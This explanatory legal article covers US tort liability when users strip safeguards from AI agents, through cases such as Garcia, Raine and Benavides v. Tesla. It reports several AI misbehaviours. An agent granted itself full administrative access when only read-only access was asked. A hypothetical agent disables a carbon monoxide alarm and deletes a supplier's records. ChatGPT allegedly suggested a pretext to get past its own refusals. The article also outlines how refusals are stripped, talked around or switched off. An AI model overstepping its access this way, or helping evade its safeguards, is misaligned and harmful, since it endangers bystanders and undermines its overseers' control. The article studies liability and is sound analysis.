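# Who is legally responsible when users strip safety features from AI agents

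## What are an AI agent's safeguards, who can remove them, and what must a victim prove?

An AI agent is a system in which a model carries out tasks through tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account, with little step-by-step direction. Unlike a chatbot, which writes text for someone to read, an agent can edit files, send emails or pay invoices. Usually, a *model developer* trains the model and someone else, such as a company or a group of volunteers, maintains the *agent framework*, the software that connects the model to tools, memory and permissions. A *deployer* runs the resulting system for a business or at home.

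All of them can build in *safeguards*, features meant to prevent harm, and anyone later in the chain can usually remove some of them. To *strip* a safeguard means to remove it or switch it off. When a stripped agent injures somebody, who pays is mostly decided by tort law, the branch of private law under which an injured person claims money from whoever is legally responsible. In the United States, tort law is largely made by judges and varies by state. Much of it was developed in cases about cars, soda bottles and asbestos, so applying it to agents requires carefully identifying who did what to which part of the agent.

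### The layers

The innermost safeguard is the trained refusal. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, and this tendency is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone who has the weights can change them. Only the developer has them for a closed model, which customers reach through the provider's servers, but anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model.

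A provider may run filters, which are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When the agent fetches a web page or a file, a probe checks the content for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. The probe runs on Anthropic's servers, so a customer cannot remove it. But a filter like this protects only the provider's service and is not part of a model's weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home does so without the provider's filters, even though they have not removed anything.

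The framework handles the approval of actions by stopping before a risky step to ask a person. The maintainers write this feature and the deployer decides whether it runs, although in a firm an administrator may fix the setting for everyone. Software has started to approve actions in the person's place. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A second program reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

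Access limits determine which systems an agent can use. An agent without the password to an alarm system cannot log in and switch the alarm off, even if its weights have been altered. The deployer gives the agent its passwords, and the owner of the account or device can also refuse access. These limits can weaken without anyone deciding to remove them. At Anthropic, for example, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control before an automatic check stopped it.

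Finally, logs record what the agent did. They don't stop it from acting, but they let people notice trouble early, and after an injury they may be the only evidence of which safeguard was off. Whoever runs the machine keeps the logs and can delete them, so a victim may have to rely on records held by the person she is suing.

| Safeguard | Who can remove it: closed model on the provider's servers | Who can remove it: open-weight model on the deployer's machine |
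|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Model developer | Anyone with a copy |
| Provider's filters | Provider | Nobody needs to; they are absent |
| Approval of actions | Deployer or administrator, if the framework has a setting; anyone able to edit its code | The same |
| Access limits | Deployer, or the owner of the account or device | The same |
| Logs | Deployer for local logs, provider for its own | Deployer |

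### Talking, switching and altering

People get past safeguards in several ways that look alike from the outside and may come out very differently in court.

One way to get past a safeguard is to word a request cleverly enough that the model does not refuse it. The weights, framework and settings remain as their makers released them, so no maker can argue in its defense that somebody altered its product. The safeguard is still in place but has failed, so strictly speaking the user has not stripped it.

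Changing a setting is different because the maker provided the setting. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission checks, and many other programs have an equivalent. A maker that offers such a mode can hardly claim it didn't foresee anyone using it. It has a stronger argument that the person who turned the mode on made a deliberate choice.

A user who alters an agent's weights or code produces something the original maker never released. The maker can then also argue that what did the damage was no longer its product, a defence with its own rules about which changes count. The difference between changing a setting and altering the product can be small. If a framework's configuration file has a line that turns approval off, a user who changes that line is using the product as supplied. If it has no such line, a user may get the same result by deleting a few lines of code. The effort and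 the danger are about equal, but only the second user has modified the product.

### How often, and at what cost

Altering an open-weight model used to take some expertise. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, May 2026) describes a test that year by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group. The Financial Times used a publicly available tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 stripped models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

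The ten-minute figure is more reliable because the newspaper did the work itself. The 13 million is the toolmaker's own count, and one person may download dozens of models without ever connecting one to a tool. Still, the figures suggest that many people who run a stripped model downloaded a copy that someone else had already altered. Google told the newspaper that the technique was "a known technical challenge facing all open models". That statement will interest plaintiffs' lawyers because it makes it hard to argue later that nobody foresaw the problem.

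OpenAI has tried a safeguard that is harder to strip. It removed dangerous material from the training data for its open-weight GPT-OSS models, so that they would have less harmful knowledge to reveal if their refusals were removed. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that this may leave a model unable to recognise that someone is using it for malicious purposes. The approach has a more basic limit for agents, which can do harm, such as deleting a file, without any dangerous knowledge.

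Switching off approval is even easier, and the best figures on how often users do it come from Anthropic. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users have at some point used the bypass mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do nearly anything on a computer. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts that do appear. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions and that users grant more freedom as they gain experience.

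A high approval rate might only mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

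These numbers warrant caution because Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing human approval with its own automatic check, and because the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose. The users in the data are also mostly programmers, and a landlord or a shopkeeper may behave differently. But the true figure would have to be far higher than 13.6% for human approval to be a dependable safeguard. A victim who complains that approval was off will have to answer this evidence, because the defendant can question whether approval would have made any difference.

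### Carelessness and defects

A victim can bring two main kinds of claim. The first is *negligence*, which requires her to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. Anyone can be negligent, whether a large company, an unpaid programmer or a landlord.

The second is *strict product liability*, under which the maker of a defective product pays without proof of carelessness. The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey (2024) traces how this rule developed in American courts in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. In the nineteenth century, a victim could generally sue only the seller she had a contract with. *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, ended that restriction for negligence, so a driver or even a pedestrian could sue a distant manufacturer.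 By the 1960s, courts were also dropping the need to prove carelessness. They reasoned that a manufacturer is best able to test its goods and can spread losses through insurance or prices, while an injured customer has little hope of finding out what went wrong in the factory.

The law recognises three kinds of defect, and some fit stripped agents better than others. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a hairline crack that makes one soda bottle explode. This will seldom help a victim, because every intact copy of a model file is identical. A *design defect* is a flaw in the plan itself, so every copy shares it. A victim might argue that the refusals were too easy to remove, or that a framework should never have let users turn off approval for every action with one click. A *failure to warn* is a lack of adequate warning about a risk that users would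 not see for themselves, such as the risk that an unattended agent may disable safety equipment to finish a task.

Strict liability for design defects is less strict than its name suggests. Most American courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which closely resembles asking whether the designer was careful. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of the law, the victim must also point to a *reasonable alternative design*, one that would have kept the benefits and reduced the danger. Sharkey notes that this requirement has not spread widely. Even so, a victim has a much stronger case if she can describe a safer version of the software than if she can say only that the existing version hurt her.

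### Is an AI system a product in American law?

All of the second route depends on there being a product. Courts have long kept strict liability away from services, so an accountant or a physician pays only for carelessness or intentional wrongdoing. They have also generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. Software sits awkwardly across both lines. (The European Union has settled the point by statute and counts software as a product.)

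The leading American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), decided in May by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character A.I., an app for conversing with artificial characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. The company argued that its app was a service and that the claims were about speech. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than from what the characters said. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks on suicide concerned content. Her design complaints were that the app did not verify ages, offered no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. A Florida trial court had made a similar distinction in 2022, when a person hit by a Lyft driver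 blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver.

Three of Garcia's four design complaints concern a missing safeguard, so the ruling is useful to someone injured by an agent whose safeguards were removed. The ruling may fit agents even better than chatbots. A chatbot's defect is hard to separate from its speech, because its words cause the harm. Switching off an alarm, as an agent might, does not seem to express any idea.

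Two other parts of the order matter for the chain of makers behind an agent. Conway allowed a claim against Google to proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the finished product. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the allegations, which included contributing AI technology to the app's design. A model inside somebody else's agent looks like a similar component. On negligence, Conway found that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. An open-weight developer will argue that it lacks such control because it cannot recall or repair a copy that someone has already downloaded, whereas Character Technologies ran its own app and could change it quickly. The obvious reply is that the developer had full control when it chose to release the weights.

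*Garcia* has limits as a precedent. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) reports that the court then refused to allow an early appeal on the question. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case never reached a jury or a higher court.

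Later suits have relied on the theory but have not settled it. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), but that title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge in California declined to pause another suit against the company that pleads both strict liability and negligence, but the order concerned overlap with a state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Google argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has told a Florida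 federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. The Florida suits arise from a 2025 mass shooting that the gunman allegedly used ChatGPT to plan, and at least one claim comes from a victim's family. That family's position is closer than the *Garcia* plaintiff's to that of a person hurt by someone else's agent. Such plaintiffs have some precedent in Florida, whose Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in the 1970s.

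Not all plaintiffs argue that AI is a product. In a suit by the insurer Nippon Life, discussed in Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, the complaint describes ChatGPT as a provider of professional services that practised law without a licence. A victim can also win without product liability. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, even though, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, the court had declined to extend product liability to social media. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* raises the objection that if the First Amendment protects what chatbots generate, most tort claims fail, whether they are based on product liability or negligence. Judge Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage of the case.

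At the end of 2026, some trial judges will let a victim try to prove that an AI system is a defective product. The newsletter writer scenarica notes in *The Warning Label* that no American appellate court has decided whether even a generated answer is a product. Free software raises a further doubt because the 1998 restatement defines a product as tangible property "distributed commercially", and extends the term to other things when people distribute and use them in a similar way. Weights that a company gives away to attract developers may meet that definition, but code that volunteers post for free is less likely to.

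### The landlord's agent

A hypothetical case lets us compare these rules on one set of facts. A company releases an open-weight model trained to refuse dangerous actions. Volunteers maintain a free agent framework that asks for approval before any risky action, with a setting to turn approval off. A landlord with a small block of flats installs the framework, turns approval off, and runs a copy of the model with its refusals stripped out. The landlord may have stripped the model personally or downloaded a copy that a stranger had stripped. The harm happens the same way in both versions, but in the second there is one more person to sue. The agent has the passwords to the building's connected devices and to an ordering system that the landlord shares with a heating supplier.

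The landlord tells the agent to clear a backlog of alerts and paperwork. One of the alerts is a low-battery warning from a carbon monoxide alarm, and the agent clears it by disabling the alarm. It clears the paperwork by deleting the supplier's records. Two nights later a boiler leaks and carbon monoxide poisons a tenant, who survives with lasting injuries.

Assume that the original model would have refused both actions, and that the landlord, if asked, would have said no to both. Either safeguard alone would then have been enough:

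| Trained refusals | Approval | Alarm disabled and records deleted? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | On | No |
| Intact | Off | No |
| Stripped | On | No |
| Stripped | Off | Yes |

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened *but for* the conduct in question. In the bottom row, which is what happened, either restoring the refusals or turning approval on would have prevented the harm. Each removal is therefore a cause, since an injury can have several causes in law. Every defendant will be tempted to argue that the removal of one safeguard didn't matter because the other would have caught the problem, but that only proves that the *other* removal was a cause too.

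The hard cases for the but-for test are those in which either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two people separately start fires that merge, and either fire would have burned down the house, the test would clear both people because removing one fire would not have saved the house. Many courts make an exception to prevent that. The tenant doesn't need the exception because her injury required both removals.

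The tenant does need to prove the two assumptions. The assumption about the model is fairly easy to check because the original weights are public, so an expert can give the unaltered model the same instructions many times and count the refusals. The assumption about the landlord is harder to prove, and Anthropic's experiment weakens her case. If landlords catch dangerous commands about as often as the paid testers did, an approval prompt would probably have changed nothing, and a claim based on its absence would fail under the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. Her lawyer would answer that a landlord can understand "disable carbon monoxide alarm" much more easily than a line of shell code.

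Proving causation also does not settle who is legally responsible for each removal. The landlord turned off approval, while the volunteers only made that possible and the company only released weights that somebody could alter. To hold the volunteers or the company liable, the tenant must show that supplying the switch, or releasing the model in that form, was careless or made the product defective. She must also show that the harm was a close enough consequence of what they did, despite the choices other people made in between.

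The supplier faces a different problem because its loss is purely financial. It lost income and paid staff to rebuild its accounts, but the deletion injured nobody and damaged no physical object. Many legal systems make such losses harder to recover outside a contract. German law's general negligence rule protects interests such as life, health and property, but not wealth as such. English and American courts commonly deny recovery unless an exception applies, while French law has no general bar. The usual justification for restricting recovery is that one careless act can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people, many of whom could have protected themselves by contract. American product liability law has a similar limit, typically compensating bodily injury and property damage but not purely financial loss.

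The supplier can argue that its records were property and that the agent destroyed them, but courts disagree on this point. If that argument fails, the supplier may be able to sue only the landlord, because their contract gives it no claim against the company or the volunteers. On the same facts, the tenant can at least try to sue everyone in the chain.

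## When is defeating a safeguard a foreseeable misuse?

In product liability, *misuse* means using a product as the maker supplied it, but in a way the maker did not intend. Standing on a dining chair is misuse, but sawing its legs shorter is alteration, which falls under other rules. A person who argues an agent out of a refusal has not changed the software, so the maker is likely to plead misuse.

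The misuse defence used to be stronger. The American Law Institute's 1965 restatement excused the seller when a customer knocked a bottle against a radiator to remove the cap, or when a child ate so much candy that it fell ill. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* explains that the 1998 restatement still holds a manufacturer responsible only for reasonably foreseeable uses, but the comments to section 2, which defines the three kinds of defect, count foreseeable misuse among them. A manufacturer must therefore design its product and write its warnings to account for misuse it should expect. Popper and Adler's *The Misuse of Product Misuse* defends this principle, arguing that a manufacturer's intentions should not defeat a claim over a use it could foresee.

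Under the same comments, however, sellers need not take precautions against every conceivable abuse. Some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that they owe no duty to guard against it. In one illustration, a college student climbs the back of a chair to reach a high shelf and falls when a bar breaks. The chair company is not liable, even though this misuse was easy to predict. Whether a misuse is legally "foreseeable" therefore depends partly on whether it can be predicted and partly on what a court thinks is reasonable to ask of the maker. Developers can predict almost any misuse of an agent, so the argument will often be about the cost of preventing it.

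A maker that never looked into the cost of further safeguards is in a weak position. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case in which a court found the misuse of an Ingersoll-Rand machine reasonably foreseeable and the company's precautions inadequate. Competitors already used various safety features. A manager testified that the company had tested no additional features, and called such testing a "complete waste of time".

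### How the states differ

The restatement is not a statute, and each state decides how much of it to follow. Pennsylvania courts, for example, declined to adopt the 1998 version in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*. The comments themselves leave the burden of proof on misuse to local law, and the states have made quite different choices:

| State | Who must prove what | Effect of unforeseeable misuse |
|---|---|---|
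| Missouri | The victim must prove a reasonably anticipated use | The claim fails |
| California | The maker must prove misuse so extraordinary that it counts as the sole cause | The claim fails; lesser misuse by the victim can reduce the award |
| Indiana | The maker must prove misuse it could not reasonably have expected | The claim fails completely |
| Arizona | The maker must prove the misuse | The jury divides the fault |

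In Michigan, a judge rather than a jury decides whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse.

The variation arises partly because misuse can affect a case in different ways. Fischer (1979) argued that it normally matters because it shows the product was not defective. A product that was safe for every use its maker should have expected has no defect, so the victim gets nothing. If the product was defective anyway, the misuse is just another cause of the injury, and it makes more sense to divide the loss.

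These rules are mostly written for cases where the victim misused the product herself. The American practice guide by Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describes the defence as barring recovery by plaintiffs who are injured because they misused a product unforeseeably. The poisoned tenant did not misuse anything, but her claim against the model developer may still fail in Indiana, because the statute there also covers misuse by "any other person", which would include her landlord.

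### When somebody else's act comes in between

When a third party misused the product, makers often argue that the misuse was a *superseding cause*. This is a later act so far outside what the defendant should have expected that the law treats it as the only legal cause, even though the defendant's conduct also contributed. Ordinary carelessness seldom qualifies because it is common enough that defendants should expect it.

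Deliberate crime is more often a superseding cause, which relieves a negligent defendant of liability. Under the 1965 Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party's crime normally has this effect unless the defendant should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for such a crime. Under a further rule, the defendant stays liable if its conduct was negligent because the crime was likely. A hotel that fits flimsy locks can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, since the locks were meant to keep burglars out. A victim could make a similar argument about refusals that a developer trained into a model to stop people from planning attacks.

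Courts have not always accepted this kind of argument. In 1998 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit rejected claims by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against the maker of the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. It held that the bombing was a supervening cause as a matter of law, so no jury heard the case. A developer whose model helped someone commit a massacre would cite that ruling.

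Several pending suits against OpenAI may show how far foreseeability extends. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) tracks a federal case brought by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly because ChatGPT drove him to it. The mother's estate is suing separately in state court. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a later suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions and then drew up a plan for her to murder her husband. These plaintiffs say the chatbot encouraged the crime, which is a stronger allegation than failing to prevent it. If the chatbot's design helped produce the killer's decision, it is hard to treat that decision as an independent cause.

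The landlord in the hypothetical case wanted a shorter list of alerts and was careless about how he got it, but he committed no deliberate crime against the tenant. The closest case to go to trial concerns a car and also involves carelessness.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and took the car to 62. The car displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake, but it kept steering. McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring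 Dillon Angulo.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) reports that McGee had 23 "strikeouts" in three months, in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He frequently got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. The owner's manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him activate it on a two-lane county road.

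Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash, since he had admitted that driving safely was his job and that he wasn't looking. Judge Beth Bloom refused to end the case on that basis. She held that an injury can have several legal causes, and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. Their experts had described safer designs, such as disabling the steering feature for a week after three forced disengagements or confining it to suitable roads. General Motors already confined Super Cruise to such roads.

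Bloom was also not persuaded that the danger was too obvious to need a warning. Everyone knows to look while driving, but she thought the proper question was whether everyone knows not to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot". A landlord may likewise know that software makes mistakes without realising that an agent might clear an alarm's low-battery alert by disabling the alarm.

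In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in losses, because Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one liable party, Tesla could have had to pay far more in compensation for the same finding.

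Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where no decision has been reported. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July with three other trade associations in support of Tesla, argues that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless customers can misuse it, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. It also argues that extra safeguards bring their own risks, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and get hit from behind. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has also made arguments to the court that overlap with a failed state bill to limit such liability.

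The brief's claim that McGee overrode every safety feature is too strong. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver presses the accelerator by 20%, and that McGee never pressed harder than that. In a later fatal crash in Texas, by contrast, the driver pushed the pedal all the way down and "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A partial override may be more dangerous than a full one because the user still has some protection and may overestimate it. Someone who turns off an agent's approval prompts and trusts its trained refusals to catch anything serious takes a similar risk.

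*Benavides* helps the tenant because the victims were bystanders, the user had defeated a safeguard, and the maker still had to pay. But a reversal on appeal could make the case much less useful. The plaintiffs could also point to years of Tesla's publicity, including its statement in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A company that releases model weights with a page of cautions has done less to encourage users to rely on its product without supervision.

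### *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI has raised misuse in a case about a chatbot. Adam Raine, 16, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence. It also includes claims for wrongful death and violation of California's unfair competition law, and a claim on behalf of Adam's estate.

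OpenAI's answer, filed that November, denied that ChatGPT caused the death and blamed misuse. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company also relied on a limitation of liability. It said Adam had broken its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited getting around its protective measures. It added that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI programmed it to work. According to the parents, ChatGPT itself suggested a pretext for getting answers to questions it otherwise refused. If they can prove that, OpenAI will struggle to call the workaround unforeseeable.

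The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that *Raine* is now one of the coordinated California cases. *Raine* has no reported ruling on the misuse defence and no trial date. Even a clear win for OpenAI might not apply to the tenant's case, because a jury could weigh Adam's conduct as the user against his family's claim, whereas the tenant never used the agent.

### Does a ban make the conduct unforeseeable?

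Many AI companies' terms of use forbid circumventing safeguards. A company that relies on such a ban is making two separate claims, that the user broke a promise and that the company had no reason to expect the user to break it.

The promise can matter a good deal between the company and the user, but it does not bind the tenant, who agreed to nothing. Under section 18 of the 1998 restatement, even a buyer's waiver does not bar an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury from a new product.

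A company's ban on a use tends to count against the company as evidence of foreseeability, because the ban suggests the company knew people might use the product that way. *In Compliance Magazine* raises the question of whether warning against a use admits that the maker foresaw it. Courts shouldn't always treat a warning as an admission, because that would leave a careful manufacturer worse off than one that gave no warning.

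Some courts have counted instructions in the maker's favour. In 2018 Indiana's Supreme Court rejected the claim of a man who was injured by his hand-held grinder after ignoring instructions about eye protection and a guard. It held that the maker could not reasonably have expected him to disregard them. But he had the instructions and was the person they were meant to protect. Under Arizona's misuse statute, breaking an instruction counts only if the injured person knew or should have known of it. Terms of use are also usually less informative than a good safety instruction. A term such as "You may not bypass our protective measures" prohibits the conduct without warning a landlord that an agent might disable an alarm.

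A company's response to violations may matter more than the wording of its ban. Tesla's manual ruled out the road McGee was on, but its software allowed it, and the company had a record of his strikeouts. A provider that detects repeated attempts to get around its safeguards and suspends the account can show that it took its ban seriously. If it logs the attempts and does nothing, the plaintiff can use those logs as evidence against it. The developer of an open-weight model running on the landlord's computer usually doesn't see such attempts, so it has no ignored logs to explain, but it can rely only on the text of its licence to show that it prohibited them.

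### Talking the agent out of a refusal

Suppose the landlord had run the original model with its weights unchanged. The agent refuses to disable the carbon monoxide alarm. The landlord then falsely tells it that an engineer has checked the boiler and found the alarm faulty, and the agent switches the alarm off.

In most states, the company would have great difficulty proving that the lie was a misuse it could not have expected. People type false statements into chat windows every day, and developers routinely test whether their models can be deceived by them. The tenant would still have to show that the model was defective, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida notes that Florida law does not require a product to be totally incapable of causing injury.

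Much would depend on how hard the landlord had to work to overcome the agent's refusal. A refusal that gives way only after an expert has spent a week devising strange prompts is probably good enough, because that attack is unusual and costly to prevent. A refusal that gives way to the first plausible excuse is harder to defend, particularly if the agent could have asked for confirmation through a separate channel before touching safety equipment. Similarly, if an agent refuses nine times and complies on the tenth, its safeguard resembles the lockout that McGee could clear by shifting into Park.

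The company could reasonably respond that alarms do develop faults, engineers do inspect boilers, and an agent that never believed its user would be useless for managing a building. Such an agent would be like a car that brakes for no reason, and the tenant's expert would need to propose a design that avoids this problem. The company would have a weaker argument that the user's lie was a superseding cause, because it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and people who make such requests often lie about why.

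## When does altering the product end the original maker's liability?

The landlord in the hypothetical case ran a copy of the model whose weights somebody had changed, so the company that released the original can plead alteration instead of misuse. American courts developed this defence largely in lawsuits that injured workers brought over factory machines with missing guards. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists early tort suits over AI models, such as *Garcia* and *Raine*, but these concern chatbots that ran as their makers had built them. A judge deciding a case about altered weights would therefore probably start from the factory machine cases.

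### A hole in the gate

In 1971, a moulding machine closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had covered the moulds with a metal gate with a Plexiglas window, and had added interlocks that kept the machine from running while the gate was open. The gate made it impossible to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, as Plastic Jewel wanted to do, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. Workers could then reach the moulds while the machine was running. The jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice and 60% to Plastic Jewel.

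In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, Chief Judge Cooke (1980) threw out the verdict against the manufacturer. He held that a maker must sell a product that is safe at the time of sale, but need not design one that is "impossible to abuse". This machine was safe when sold because an intact gate would have made the accident impossible. Reed-Prentice knew that its customer altered the gates, since its representatives had visited the plant before the sale and seen two identical machines with holes in their gates. Cooke held that this knowledge made no difference, because foreseeability is irrelevant when someone consciously bypasses a built-in safety feature. He rejected both the negligence and strict liability claims.

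Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting, thought Reed-Prentice had been careless and compared the sale to giving a loaded gun to a young boy. Plastic Jewel had already bought three of the machines and cut the same hole in each. According to expert testimony, controls that kept both of the operator's hands busy would have cost $200, and a vertical gate $400 to $500, on a $28,000 machine.

Cooke's main answer was that the plaintiff's theory would make manufacturers liable for all product-related injuries. He recognised that workers' compensation law often prevents an injured employee from suing the employer who removed the guard, but he did not accept this as a reason to make the manufacturer pay. The poisoned tenant, by contrast, can sue her landlord, so a court may see even less reason to extend the maker's liability, at least if the landlord can pay.

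### Alterations the maker should expect

New Jersey's Supreme Court took a different approach four years later. Manuel Soler worked at a die-casting machine that its manufacturer had sold without a safety gate or an interlock. Originally, an operator had to press a button to start each cycle. Soler's employer added a trip wire, so that each finished casting started the next cycle as it fell, and a gate that was supposed to cut the power when open. When Soler reached in to free a jammed casting, the machine restarted and caught his hand. The trial judge dismissed his case, reasoning that the employer had made "an entirely different functional machine".

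In *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp*, Justice Handler (1984) held that a substantial alteration did not by itself end the manufacturer's liability, and sent the case back for a new trial. A jury could find the alteration substantial, which in New Jersey means that it materially changed the machine's design or function and affected the danger of using it. The jury could still find that the missing gate and interlock were an original defect that contributed to the accident. Handler also held that a manufacturer is responsible for harm from an alteration if it could have foreseen the alteration and either prevented it or reduced the danger.

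*Soler* and *Robinson* conflict more in their reasoning than on their facts. Soler's machine had no guard when it was sold, so he might have had a case in New York too. The two approaches lead to different results when a product is safe as sold and someone then makes it dangerous in a predictable way, as happened to the landlord's model.

New Jersey courts assess foreseeability as of the day the product left the maker's control. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the maker need not actually have foreseen the particular alteration. The release date matters for open-weight models because knowledge about stripping safety features has spread quickly. A company that released a model before anyone had published an easy stripping tool can say that it did not expect ordinary landlords to run stripped copies, but a company releasing one at the end of 2026 would have difficulty saying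 so.

### Where the other states stand

Some legislatures have enacted the defence. Rhode Island protects the maker when a later alteration was "a substantial cause" of the injury, whether or not the maker could have foreseen it. North Carolina also protects the maker, unless the alteration followed the maker's instructions or had its "express consent". Arizona's defence covers only an alteration that was "not reasonably foreseeable", and Michigan's is also limited to unforeseeable alterations. Cooke nevertheless cited the Arizona statute in support of his own rule. Handler relied on earlier decisions applying the law of Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, California and Missouri.

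| Approach | Examples | The tenant's design claim over the stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration of a safe product ends liability | New York, Rhode Island, North Carolina | Fails unless an exception applies |
| Only unforeseeable alteration ends liability | New Jersey, Arizona, Michigan; decisions under California, Missouri, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania law | Survives the defence if the company should have expected stripping, but she must still prove a defect |

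North Carolina's exception could matter a great deal for open-weight models because many of their licences expressly allow anyone to modify the weights. The tenant would argue that such a licence is consent to the alteration that injured her. A company whose licence allows adaptation but forbids removing safeguards would reply that it never consented to their removal. A company that used a general-purpose software licence, with no such restriction, would find it harder to make that argument.

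In New York, the tenant's own evidence hurts her claim against the original maker. To prove that stripping the model caused her injury, she has to show that the original would have refused to disable the alarm. The more convincingly she shows this, the more her case resembles *Robinson*, where the intact gate would have prevented the accident. The defence covers alterations by any third party, so it applies whether the landlord stripped the model or downloaded a copy that a stranger had stripped.

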